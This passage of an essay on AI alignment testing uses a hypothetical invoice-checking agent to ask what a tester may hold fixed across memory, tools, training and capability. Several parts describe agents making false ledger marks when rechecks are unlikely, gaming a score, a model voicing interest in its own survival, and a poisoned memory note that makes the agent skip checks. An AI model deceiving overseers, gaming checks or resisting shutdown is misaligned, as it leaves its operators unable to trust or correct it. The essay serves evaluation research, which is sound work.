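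The argument from staged opportunities also assumes that no significant selection process during deployment favours misaligned goals. An agent that saves its best-rated runs and imitates them undergoes selection even if its weights don't change. If the invoice agent gets its best ratings for batches with no open items, its memory may fill up with runs in which it skipped checks.

Balesni and colleagues deliberately define scheming broadly enough to include behaviour that first emerges in deployment, from what a model learns in its context. A promise not to fine-tune the agent is therefore not enough to rule out such behaviour. If memory is part of the agent, the invoice agent changes itself as soon as it writes its first note. The company can't assume that the agent will stay as it was when tested, so it needs evidence that covers the notes the agent writes later.

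## Changing the agent's capabilities

Notes and further training can also make an agent better at its work. An agent that behaves well partly because it can't do anything else may behave differently once it can. The company that uses the invoice agent will probably upgrade it eventually, so the accountants may ask whether it would still make its checks if it were much more capable.

### Judging an agent by its most capable version

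In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky poses this question in its most extreme form. He asks developers to suppose that their AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the code now running would then do harm, he argues, they should treat that as a bug today. The AI passes if it stays harmless or fails safely, for example by pausing to ask its users.

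Yudkowsky argues that safety shouldn't depend on guesses about what an advanced agent can't find out or do, because developers can't be very confident of such limits. If NASA found that a rocket's engines would explode whenever four planets lined up, its engineers would fix the code, even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century. Yudkowsky would rather have the agent detect sudden gains in its own ability and pause until someone approves than have programmers watch for them and press a pause button, which works only if they can react in time. He still wants precautions based on the agent's likely abilities, but as a second line of defence.

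Evan Hubinger's definition of "intent alignment", in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, also covers behaviour beyond the agent's current capabilities. An agent is intent aligned if the optimal policy for its objective would do nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous. The optimal policy is how the agent would behave if it never made mistakes. Hubinger defines the objective as whatever the agent appears to be optimising for, as recovered from its behaviour by "perfect inverse reinforcement learning".

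A commenter on the definition described a robot that wants to win at chess. A weak robot makes good moves, but a stronger one might drug its opponent's tea. The commenter asked whether the definition concerned the robot's present opportunities or any it might ever have. Hubinger reworded the definition to refer to optimal policies, but this doesn't fully answer the question, because the optimal policy depends on the available facts and actions. Another commenter doubted that "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" has a clear meaning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem supports this doubt, because the same behaviour fits many objectives, each with its own optimal policy.

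Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, suggested to Christiano that an AI is X% aligned if, with infinite computing power, it would achieve X% of the greatest value that is physically possible. Christiano replied that this describes the agent's behaviour under infinite computation but not in the real world, where an AI's imperfect understanding of people matters a great deal. He suggested calling the property "asymptotic" alignment and keeping "aligned" for the system as built. Dai answered that Christiano's own definition, which only requires an AI to try to do what its operator wants, also excuses honest misunderstandings.

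Dai is right about misunderstandings, but unlimited computation would also hide some bad objectives. Suppose the invoice agent values finishing on time more than honest checks, but skips checks only when its computing budget is running out. With an infinite budget it would never skip one, so it would look aligned even though the agent the company uses falsifies its ledger.

Scott Garrabrant's *Robustness to Scale* asks whether a design would survive changes in ability, and distinguishes three kinds:

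- Scaling up: the design doesn't rely on the AI being too weak to find a harmful way of reaching its goal.
- Scaling down: the design doesn't rely on the AI being highly capable, or at least it fails gracefully when the AI is not.
- Relative scale: the design doesn't rely on its parts being about equally capable.

The last would matter if the company used a second model to review the invoice agent's marks. If it upgraded only the agent, the agent might find false marks that the old reviewer couldn't recognise as false. Garrabrant accepts that developers may have to use systems that lack these kinds of robustness, but says they should then be careful not to push those systems too far.

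### Many ways to become more capable

Carlsmith objects to judging an agent by what an unlimited version of it would do. He doubts that there is a single omnipotent version of himself, or of the Coca-Cola company, because an agent could become more capable in many ways, and these could lead to different behaviour. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he therefore recommends asking what would result from a particular process, such as a certain kind of retraining.

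One might expect this objection to fail for an agent with an explicit objective. Suppose a planning program gets 1 point for every invoice it closes and loses 5 for every false mark the accountants find. It has an invoice with no delivery record. It can pass the invoice on for 0 points or make a false mark. If the accountants recheck 30% of marks at random, the expected score for a false mark is

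$$1 - 5 \times 0.3 = -0.5$$

so the program passes the invoice on. The table shows what it does after several improvements, with the objective unchanged.

| Improvement | Best choice for the invoice |
|---|---|
| Faster calculation | Pass it on, as before |
| Knowing which marks the accountants will recheck | Make a false mark if they won't recheck this one |
| Being able to get the missing record from the carrier | Get the record and check the invoice honestly |
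| Omnipotence | Any way of closing it without losing points |

Even if the program were omnipotent, its behaviour would depend on how it breaks ties, because an honest mark and an undiscovered false mark both earn 1 point. A cautious tester could fail the program because one of its highest-scoring options is bad, which seems to be in the spirit of Yudkowsky's test. But she would learn little about what it would do at intermediate levels of ability. For example, the program behaves worse if it learns the recheck schedule but better if it gains access to the carrier's records.

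Under Hubinger's definition, whether the program is intent aligned depends on which facts and actions the tester lets the optimal policy use. With only the program's present information and options, the optimal policy passes the invoice on, so the program is intent aligned on this invoice. If the optimal policy may also use the recheck schedule, the program is not intent aligned on it.

For a language model, even the omnipotent version is unclear. Yudkowsky asks what the code now running would do. That question makes sense for a planner with a list of facts and a list of options, because a tester can lengthen both lists. A language model has no such lists. The tester could put new facts in its prompt, train it on them, or give it a tool that answers any question. The same weights might respond differently to the prompt and to the tool, but training would change the weights and perhaps the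 objective.

The tester can't include every way of making an agent more capable, because one way is to replace its weights with those of a stronger, misaligned model. Every agent would fail that test, so it couldn't distinguish aligned agents from misaligned ones.

I think a weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument holds. A developer who discovers that the planner's honesty depends on random rechecks should already worry about it. She doesn't need to define an omnipotent planner, only to name one plausible improvement that would make this planner dishonest, such as access to the recheck schedule.

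### Agents too weak to judge

Very weak agents are also difficult to judge. Christiano says that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with the person it works for, it may not be meaningful to ask whether it is aligned with that person.

Suppose an early version of the invoice agent couldn't read scanned documents and marked invoices more or less at random. It might make false marks in half its runs, but those marks would be poor evidence that it wanted a false ledger or anything else. If a later version can read the scans and makes false marks in 2% of runs, the company shouldn't conclude that the agent's objectives have improved, because the later version may be the first whose objectives the test could measure.

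A tester can reduce this problem by checking ability separately. Before counting false marks, she can ask the agent which documents belong to which invoice, then judge its motives only on the invoices where it answers correctly. An agent that passes this check may still have failed to use its ability during the actual run, for instance because it lost its place. An agent could also fail the check on purpose to have its false marks excused.

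A well-meant design can also fail because the agent is too weak. Garrabrant describes a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts only on those predictions. It works if the predictions are accurate, but errors can compound when the system combines predictions of many people, and it could end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. If each of 20 predictions is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all 20 are right only 36% of the time.

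### What each kind of improvement leaves unchanged

Carlsmith's advice to name the process also helps a tester decide whether her results are still about the same agent.

| Process | What changes | What can stay fixed | Is it the same agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking time | Length of the reasoning | Weights, prompt, tools | Yes |
| More tools | Available actions and information | Weights | Yes, if the agent is the model alone |
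| Further training | Weights | Architecture, prompt, tools | A modified version |
| Larger successor | Number and values of the weights, often the training data too | Prompt, tools, test tasks | No |

A tester can sometimes avoid all four by giving the agent the output of an ability it lacks. The invoice agent can't predict which invoices the accountants will recheck, but the tester can put a list of them in its input. If the agent then skips checks on all the others, she has learnt something about the present agent without changing its weights. However, the list may make the agent suspect a test. The method also works better for knowledge than for skills, because adding a sentence to the prompt can't give an agent the ability to persuade an accountant to do whatever it wants.

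*SchemeArena* (2026), a set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, similarly uses guidance to separate whether an agent schemes voluntarily from whether it can carry out a scheme when guided. The experimenters tested models including o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two sizes of Qwen3 in workplaces containing tools, data and files. GPT-4o simulated the tool results for every model, so their source stayed the same.

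This separation matters because the rate of successful scheming depends on both:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose one agent tries in 20% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, while another tries in 2% of runs and always succeeds. Both succeed in 2% of runs. If greater ability made every attempt succeed and changed nothing else, the first agent's success rate would rise to 20% and the second's would stay at 2%. Greater ability might also change how often an agent tries, as it did for the planner with the recheck schedule.

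### More thinking time

The clearest experiments keep a model's weights fixed and change how long it reasons before it answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the manager would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either correcting the mistake or accepting the praise.

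The experimenters either read off the probabilities of the two answers immediately or first told the model to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences. They tested open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash at three levels of reasoning. Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time. They were significantly more likely to choose it after reasoning, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest.

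Yuan and colleagues doubt that the extra time made the models more honest by letting them work out why honesty was better. They asked another model to predict each answer from the reasoning, cutting off the text before it revealed the decision. The predictions were right for about 97% of the honest answers but only 53% of the deceptive ones, roughly chance. Paraphrasing the question, drawing a new answer or adding noise to the activations also reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that deception is a less stable state, so reasoning tends to move models out of it.

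Longer reasoning may change some answers in much the same way as noise does, and noise doesn't make a model more capable. A useful control would have the model write the same number of sentences about something irrelevant. If that also made it more honest, the improvement wouldn't be due to better reasoning about the dilemma.

The comparison of new draws is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks. When a model answers the same dilemma twice with independent draws, "honest, then deceptive" is as likely as "deceptive, then honest". If 80% of its answers are honest, its deceptive answers must flip four times as often as its honest ones, whatever the cause. Yuan and colleagues got better evidence by asking the model for an answer after each sentence of its reasoning. In a sample with equal numbers of runs that ended up switching in each direction, the model stayed honest for longer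 stretches than it stayed deceptive.

More reasoning doesn't always improve a model's answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models about self-preservation, allowing Claude Sonnet 4 up to 16,384 reasoning tokens. Most models' answers stayed stable, but Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in its own survival as its reasoning grew longer. It tended to flatly deny any such interest when it answered without reasoning, but gave more nuanced answers about itself as it reasoned more, and the study counted these as less safe.

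That could mean extra time brought out a worse objective, or only that it made the model less likely to give a stock denial. Neither experiment measured what an agent does with real tools. Still, they give the company a reason to test the invoice agent at the reasoning length it will use, and at longer ones if the company plans to raise the limit.

Hägele and colleagues found that even with the task and reasoning budget fixed, runs with more reasoning or more actions tended to have more incoherent errors. The extra reasoning may have caused the inconsistency, but a run that has already become inconsistent may also take longer. To separate these explanations, the tester has to set the length of the runs rather than compare runs whose length varied naturally.

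### More tools

A new tool can make an agent more capable without changing its weights, but it also gives the agent new opportunities. Suppose the invoice agent can only read delivery records, and the company then gives it a tool that edits them. If it starts forging records, its objective may not have changed, since it couldn't forge them before.

Experiments that change agents' tools have mostly measured success at ordinary tasks. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) tested nine models with 32 variants of their tool sets, including versions with 0.07 to 10.6 times the original number of functions. Merging tools generally hurt performance more than splitting them. Most changes to the descriptions or order of arguments made little difference, though meaningless function names hurt the smallest Qwen2.5 model. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) removed tools from agents that investigate problems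 in production software. Removing a useless tool raised the share of useful tool calls.

These results concern competence, but they matter for alignment tests because a new tool can also confuse an agent. If false marks become more common after the company adds the editing tool, the agent may be using its new opportunity or struggling with a longer list of tools. The tester can separate these explanations by adding an irrelevant tool, such as a weather lookup, in a third set of runs. If the rates were, hypothetically, 2% with the original tools, 3% with the weather tool and 12% with the editing tool, the longer list would probably account for about 1 of the 10 extra percentage points.

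She should also check what the agent does with the tool. The company might want it to correct a typing error in a delivery record, which is different from inventing a delivery.

### Further training

Further training can both improve an agent's skills and change its objectives. Rewarding the invoice agent for correct marks or for finished batches might make it faster in either case, but rewarding finished batches could also teach it to value an empty list over an accurate ledger. It is therefore too vague to say that "more training" makes the agent better or worse, because the effect depends on what the training rewards.

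Carlsmith distinguishes keeping a system aligned as its capabilities change from full alignment, which concerns the system with its present capabilities. He adds that designers who improve a system should also worry about altering its objectives. A tester therefore can't assume that training left the objectives unchanged, and has to test the new version.

### Comparing different models

It would be convenient to learn the effect of capability by comparing models, since developers often release larger ones. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models from nine developers in 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who applied pressure over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each model from 1 to 5 on 37 behaviours, such as resisting flattery and long-term sabotage. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others,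 and a single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation.

The experimenters compared this general alignment factor with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability, for 19 of the models. The correlation was 0.72, so capability statistically accounts for about half the variation in alignment scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). With only 19 models, the approximate 95% interval for the correlation is 0.39 to 0.88, and even this range assumes that models from the same developer are independent.

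The correlation doesn't show that making a model more capable makes it more aligned. A developer with more money and staff may build more capable models and also put more work into alignment training. Let r(E, C) be the correlation of that work with capability and r(E, A) its correlation with alignment. If capability had no effect of its own, and the relations were linear with no other common causes, the correlation between capability and alignment would be

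$$r(C, A) = r(E, C) \times r(E, A)$$

Two correlations of 0.85 would be enough to produce 0.72.

Petrova and Burden think closed models scored higher on average than open ones (4.05 versus 3.41) probably because of greater investment in alignment. They acknowledge that the general factor could come from developers applying similar training to many behaviours. Comparing models from one developer removes some, but not all, of these differences.

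| Developer | Models, from smaller to larger | Alignment scores |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 14B, 32B, 235B | 3.31, 3.32, 3.77 |
| Google | Gemini 3.0 Flash, Pro | 3.70, 4.00 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Opus | 4.66, 4.65 |
| Mistral | Small 3.2, Medium 3.1, Large 3 | 3.05, 3.16, 2.92 |

The scores rise with size at Alibaba and Google, barely change at Anthropic, and are lowest for Mistral's largest model. Two or three models per developer are too few to establish how size affects the scores, and their training may differ in more than scale.

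The alignment score may also partly measure ability. A model without a bad objective may still give in to a manipulative user because it fails to notice the manipulation. The judge's overall scores agreed well with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.84), but the judge and the raters often cited different faults (agreement of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect). This disagreement matters when testing whether a failure came from the model's objectives.

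Other tests had different results. Petrova and Burden cite work in which honesty didn't correlate with general capability, and a benchmark for unethical behaviour in text-based games on which safety and capability were negatively correlated. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether agents working in a computer terminal used relevant cues in their environment while ignoring unrelated instructions. It called this task alignment, and measured capability separately as the share of tasks solved on another benchmark.

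| Model | Tasks solved | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 72% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved nearly the same share of tasks but differed by 49 points in task alignment. GPT-5.5 used relevant cues better than all the other models, but it also often carried out the unrelated instructions. It may have mistaken these instructions for something the user wanted, in which case its behaviour was an error and not misaligned in Christiano's sense. Either way, a tester could not have predicted from a model's capability how it would treat those instructions.

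If the company replaces the invoice agent with a larger model, the old test results are at best indirect evidence about the new one. They may help the company judge the developer's methods, especially if several earlier models did well, but the company still needs to test the new agent on its own invoices.

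## Rules for deciding what may be held fixed

Before the company tests its new agent, someone has to list what will stay the same, and two careful people could write different lists. Suppose the agent makes false marks in 2 out of 100 runs with any notes it wrote itself. Then somebody gets into its memory folder and edits a note about the supplier Hartmann. The note used to say that Hartmann's March invoices had all matched their delivery records, and now it says that Hartmann's invoices never need checking. With the same batch and seeds, the agent now makes false marks in 40 out of 100 runs, and the company's limit is 5.

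The developer says the agent was fine until somebody broke it, while the accountants say an agent that stops checking because of one line of text was never fine. They disagree about whether the edit is an admissible change, and more test runs won't settle that. Each of the four rules below offers a way to decide, but they don't all give the same answer.

### Hold fixed what deployment will hold fixed

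The company wants to know what the agent will do in its own office, so the tester should hold fixed whatever will be constant there and vary the rest. Philosophers of knowledge use a similar standard. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, adopt William Alston's suggestion that a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it would mostly produce truths across the range of situations people typically encounter.

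This rule gives sensible results for the sampling seed. The agent in the office will draw at random, so a tester should vary the seed, even though switching off the random draws would let her repeat a run exactly. She should hold the prompt fixed, because nobody plans to change it. The rule also excludes the world in which a mark in the ledger cuts off a hospital's power.

Deployment conditions change, often in ways that nobody predicted. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise this objection to their own proposal to study agents in simulations. People keep changing how they use AI agents, so a simulation stays relevant only if its builders can predict future use. A list of fixed conditions can be unreliable even when each condition is fairly stable. If the tester holds ten features of the office fixed, and each has an independent 95% chance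 of lasting the year, the chance that all ten last is about 60%.

A good test result can lead people to change the conditions the test held fixed. The planning program that gains 1 point for closing an invoice and loses 5 for a discovered false mark makes no false marks while the accountants recheck 30% of marks at random. The company sees a perfect ledger and cuts the rechecks to 10% to save time. A false mark is now worth an average of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 points, and the program starts making them. The tester was right about the recheck rate on the day of the test, but her result led the company to change it.

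She can reply by holding fixed only what somebody has committed to keeping fixed and would notice changing. The prompt qualifies if the company controls it, and the recheck rate qualifies if the finance director commits to it, but the mix of suppliers doesn't. Even the weights don't qualify if the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer can replace it without notice. When anything on the list of fixed features changes, the claim lapses until somebody repeats the test. This rule covers only the listed features, so it can't protect the company against changes to features that nobody thought to include.

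### Count every change that the agent or a foreseeable outsider could cause

A tester can instead start from what might change. Under this rule, the test may include a change if it could result from the agent's ordinary work or from the actions of an outsider the company can foresee. These changes can happen without anyone deciding to build a different agent.

The rule handles memory well, because every note the agent might write in a month counts, even though nobody can know the notes in advance. Misleading emails that a supplier might send also count. Swapping in another model's weights doesn't count if nobody outside the developer's staff could do it. For that case, the rule gives the same result as the brain-surgery argument, and nobody has to decide which channels the designers intended.

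But "could" is a matter of degree. Any supplier can send an email, while editing the memory folder requires a password and altering the weights requires control of a server. The agent's own work could in principle produce almost any note, because the model gives nearly every fragment of text some probability. If a note has ten fragments, each with a probability of one in a thousand, the agent would write it once in 10³⁰ attempts. If that were enough for "could", the test would exclude almost no possible note.

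David Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that "if p, then not q" and "if p and q, then r" can both be true, and that the second can still be informative. For example, it may be true that if Hartmann tried to get into the memory folder, the attempt would fail, and also that if Hartmann tried and succeeded, the agent would skip its checks. The second supposition is more far-fetched, but the company can still ask what would happen in that case.

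The tester can rank the changes by the effort they take and report a result for each, so she doesn't need a sharp line between possible and impossible changes.

| Change | What it takes | Runs with false marks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a mistaken note | Nothing unusual | 3 in 100 |
| A supplier sends a misleading email | An email address | 4 in 100 |
| Someone edits a note | A stolen password | 40 in 100 |
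| Someone retrains the model to skip checks | Control of the developer's servers | 95 in 100 |

This agent stays within the limit until somebody steals a password, and the company can decide whether that is good enough. Deliberate attacks are better ranked by the effort they take than by how often they have happened, because an outsider who learns that one edited note gets bills paid unchecked will try it more often. Somebody still has to judge whether, for example, stealing a password takes more effort than bribing an accountant, so the rule replaces one hard yes-or-no question with several easier comparisons.

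### Hold fixed whatever in the agent causes the behaviour

The results so far depend heavily on the office and its passwords. Someone who wants to know about the agent itself may prefer a rule from the philosophy of dispositions.

Lewis credits C. B. Martin with refuting the obvious account of dispositions, on which a glass, for example, is fragile if it would break when struck. *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (Schrenk, 2010) also describes Martin's example, a wire attached to a machine called an "electro-fink". The machine makes a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so anyone who tests the wire by touching it gets a shock, even though the wire was harmless until then. On its reverse setting, the machine cuts the power to a live wire at the moment of contact, so touching the wire produces no current.

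Lewis calls a disposition "finkish" if it would vanish as soon as somebody tested it. He imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one glass and stands ready to make it unbreakable if anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break, but Lewis holds that it is still fragile, because it is an exact copy of fragile glasses from the same production line and its protection comes from the sorcerer.

A glass in good packing also survives a blow, but for a different reason. The packing absorbs the force without changing the glass. Some philosophers say the packing "masks" the glass's fragility, as an antidote masks a poison's toxicity.

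Tests of agents can go wrong in all these ways. Suppose the developer's software adds "check everything twice" to the prompt whenever a request comes from a known tester's account. The agent's readiness to skip checks is finkish, because it disappears when the test begins. If the ledger software instead rejects any mark on an unopened document, it masks that readiness. A test can also create the fault it finds. If the tester runs a hundred harmless batches without clearing the memory, the agent may fill it with notes that nothing ever goes wrong, and then start skipping checks.

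Lewis repairs the definition by holding fixed the property that helps cause the response. Roughly, a thing is disposed to give a certain response to a stimulus if it has some property B of its own such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the two together would cause the response. B must also be everything that the thing itself contributes to causing the response. Otherwise the definition would count a glass as fragile when it has only half of what it needs to break and would gain the other half on being struck.

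We can't simplify this by holding everything inside the glass fixed, because then the glass couldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. Lewis remarks that such a glass would only astonish a knowledgeable observer. Likewise, a model whose activations couldn't change couldn't read an invoice. We also can't hold the glass's dispositions fixed because, as Martin warned, the definition is supposed to explain what a disposition is.

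The philosopher John Martin Fischer, in work partly written with Mark Ravizza, applies a related rule to moral responsibility, building on examples by Harry Frankfurt. In a typical one, a man decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a neurosurgeon is ready to stimulate his brain if he shows any sign of deciding otherwise. He shows none, so the surgeon never acts. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) argues that the man may be responsible for his action even though he had no real alternative.

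To judge the man, Fischer holds fixed the kind of mechanism that actually produced the choice, which was ordinary practical reasoning. He then asks whether the man, still reasoning in that way, would respond suitably if he had good reasons to act differently. What the man would do under brain stimulation is irrelevant, because that would be a different mechanism. (By "mechanism", Fischer means little more than a way of coming to act.)

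This rule is useful when a company monitors its agents. Suppose a second model watches two invoice agents and corrects any step that would lead to a false mark. Each agent completes 100 runs with a perfect ledger, but the monitor intervenes in none of the first agent's runs and 20 of the second's. A tester who holds the monitor fixed, because the office will always use it, gets the same result for both. If she holds fixed only how each agent makes its decisions and leaves out the monitor, the second agent fails. The company needs to know this before it moves either agent to an office without a monitor.

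### Broad and narrow descriptions of a cause

Fischer assumes that people can tell, in clear cases, whether two mechanisms are the same. Many cases aren't clear, and the result can depend on how broadly the tester describes the mechanism.

Philosophers of knowledge call this the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In Conee and Feldman's example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that leads to her belief is a case of seeing, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Some of these types of process are much more reliable than others, and a reliabilist has to say which one matters.

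A tester faces the same choice when she wants to know what kind of process led to a false mark. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs have a false mark, and she looks closely at one of those 20.

| Description of the process | Runs it covers | Bad runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a batch | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Processing a batch after reading its notes | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Processing a batch after reading that a supplier needs no checks | 20 | 15 | 75% |
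| Processing this batch in exactly this way | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All four descriptions are true of the run she is looking at. If the limit is 5%, the process passes under the first description and fails under the other three.

Conee and Feldman argue that a solution must follow a general principle, give plausible results, and not build the desired judgement into the description. They compare "the relevant type" of process with "the suitable type" of horse, which explains nothing about racing if people decide which horses were suitable after seeing who won. Similarly, a tester should describe the mechanism before she sees the results. She also can't describe it as "honest processing", because every dishonest run would then count as a different mechanism.

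Looking inside the model may not settle which variables can be held fixed. Conee and Feldman consider letting science choose the type of a process, but object that one process can belong to many scientific kinds. Recognising a face is an electrochemical process, a perceptual process and a visual process. An engineer could likewise describe the same computation in a model as a process in a few units, a larger circuit or the whole network.

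Another proposal, in *Belief-independent processes and the generality problem for reliabilism* (2005), is to group processes that start from scenes that look the same to the perceiver and produce the same kind of belief. Under this rule, an agent that can't tell an edited note from a genuine one would be using the same process when it acts on either. That seems reasonable, but it makes the result depend on how well the agent spots edited notes.

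Carl Ginet suggested that Fischer could avoid the problem by holding fixed the agent as he actually was, with all the dispositions he had at the time. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, welcomes the idea but worries that it still requires an account of what distinguishes the agent as he was from the agent as he would have been. The distinction is easier to draw for software than for people, since the company can save an exact copy of the weights, prompt and notes. But activations and notes have to change during a run, so the tester must still decide which changes leave the agent the same. She also can't hold all its dispositions fixed without assuming what she wanted to test.

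Conee and Feldman think the prospects of solving the generality problem are "worse than bleak". But a tester only wants to help a company make a decision, which doesn't require a general theory of justification, so she can choose descriptions that the company can act on. The company could stop the agent from using notes, so it's useful to know that 16% of runs with notes go badly, compared with 0.4% of runs without them. It can't act on the fact that one particular run went badly 100% of the time.

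### Never hold fixed what the verdict depends on

Suppose the developer promises that the agent will stay aligned through next year's updates as long as the updates don't change its objectives. By definition, misaligned behaviour comes from an agent's objectives, so if those are good now and stay the same, no update can make the agent misaligned. The promise is true, but the company learns nothing about the updates from it.

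The variables held fixed in a test may influence the result, but they mustn't imply it. Influence alone can't rule a variable out, because the weights affect every result and most tests hold them fixed. Before running anything, the tester can list everything she holds fixed and everything she assumes about the agent at the start, then check whether the result already follows. Or she can try to describe an agent that fits the list and would fail the test. In the developer's case this is impossible, because no agent that fits the list could break the promise.

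Some tests that hold objectives fixed pass this check. For example, a tester might keep the invoice agent's objectives the same, let it predict which invoices the accountants will look at again, and count its false marks. An agent that wants a tidy ledger, and checks invoices only because it might be caught, fits her list but would fail the test. Her test is informative because she doesn't assume that the objectives were good to begin with.

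Sometimes the definition of a word hides the circularity. Fischer holds that if responsibility did require alternatives, the mere possibility of something else happening wouldn't be enough. The alternative would have to be "robust", or have enough "Oomph". William Rowe objected that Fischer had won by defining "Oomph" so that Rowe's preferred theory was bound to lack it. Fischer replied that he had given separate reasons, for instance that the possibility of something different happening by accident doesn't give a person control over what he does.

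Whether or not this answers Rowe, it is the right kind of reply. A developer might define the agent's "real" objective as the one it has when nobody else has edited its memory. Under that definition, no memory edit could ever reveal a bad objective. That result is convenient for the developer, who would need some other reason for the definition.

A deeper difficulty is that it may be impossible to tell whether an agent's objectives have stayed the same. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that one can't objectively measure whether a system is directed towards a goal. In their example, a mouse that walks through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. In general, it's hard to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more detail added. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well at getting cheese as any mouse could.

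A goal may depend partly on the agent's surroundings. For example, a mouse may have learnt to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. So a tester who keeps everything inside an agent the same hasn't necessarily kept its goal the same.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learnt. These other classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about AI agents because classifying points isn't much of a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the classifiers may have failed because of their own limitations. Activations may also be more informative than raw weights. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in a model's activations that predicted its preferences.

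The problem with fine details does affect the invoice agent. Before the edit, its objective might have been to check every invoice, or to check every invoice that its notes don't exempt. Both objectives fit everything it had done. If it was the first, the edit seems to have changed the objective, but if it was the second, the edit changed only the notes. The developer and the accountants could therefore both claim to have held the objective fixed but mean different things.

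The rule survives this objection, because a tester can leave objectives off her list without knowing what they are. She can instead list the weights, prompt, tools and seeds, which she can compare exactly. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what the agents want. *Functional Emotion Without Character* likewise calls for evidence that an agent's value-sensitive dispositions stay stable when its incentives change, which a tester can't collect if she has already assumed that stability. A tester who follows the rule learns how often the agent made false marks, but still has to infer whether it made them by mistake.

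### The edited note

The check for circularity stops the developer from saying that his claim covered only the agent with its original objectives and that the edit changed them. No agent that started out aligned could prove such a claim false. The accountants also have to be careful, because if they say that an aligned agent would never skip a check because of a note, they will fail every agent that follows a manager's written instruction to exempt a supplier.

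If the tester holds fixed what deployment will hold fixed, the result depends on who will edit the folder in deployment. If only the agent is allowed to write there and the company intends to keep it that way, the tester leaves out other people's edits, and the agent passes with 2 bad runs in 100. If the folder is on a shared drive that the accountants tidy every month, such edits are routine, so the tester includes them, and the agent fails with 40 bad runs in 100.

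The result for the locked folder is different if we count every change that a foreseeable outsider could cause. Hartmann would gain from unchecked invoices, and people do steal passwords, so the edit is admissible and the agent fails.

How the rule about causes applies depends on what counts as part of the agent. The tester can restore the original note and confirm that the rate falls back to 2 in 100. If the agent is the model alone, the note is part of the stimulus, and the agent contributes only its weights. By Lewis's definition, the model was already disposed to skip checks when it read such a note. If the agent includes its memory, then before the edit it had only part of what it takes to skip Hartmann's checks, like the glass that would gain the other half when struck. In that case, the edit gave the agent a disposition it didn't have before.

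Fischer's rule also allows two answers. If the mechanism is "acting on its notes", the edit left it in place and the 40 bad runs count. If the mechanism is "acting on what it has found out for itself", the edit replaced it and the runs don't count. Fischer adds that a person is responsible only if the mechanism is his own, and that secret manipulation prevents this. That is a good reason not to blame someone, but the company isn't assigning blame, and an unchecked bill costs it just as much if somebody has manipulated the agent.

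| Rule | Does the edit count? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed what deployment holds fixed | No, if only the agent may write to the folder | Passes |
| Count what a foreseeable outsider could cause | Yes, if someone could steal the password | Fails |
| Hold fixed what causes the behaviour | Depends on the agent's boundary and the description of the mechanism | Either |
| Never hold fixed what the verdict depends on | Doesn't say, but excludes the developer's circular defence | None |

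The two rules that conflict over the locked folder suit different decisions. A company that wants to start using the agent on Monday can reasonably hold the folder fixed if somebody watches for intruders. A developer who sells the agent to 500 companies can't make the same assumption about all of them. If each company has an independent 1% chance per year of such an edit to its folder, the chance that at least one folder is edited within a year is over 99%.

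None of these rules can tell the tester whether the agent skipped its checks because it wanted to finish or because it trusted its notes. She can test this by changing the note again, so that it says Hartmann's invoices need checking twice. An agent that merely trusts its notes should follow this one about as often as the one that saved it work. If it follows the convenient note in 40 runs out of 100 and the inconvenient one in only 5, it is treating its notes selectively, which a preference for finishing early would explain. The tester should also confirm that the agent can check an invoice twice when a manager asks it to, since the low figure might otherwise only mean that it finds the task difficult.
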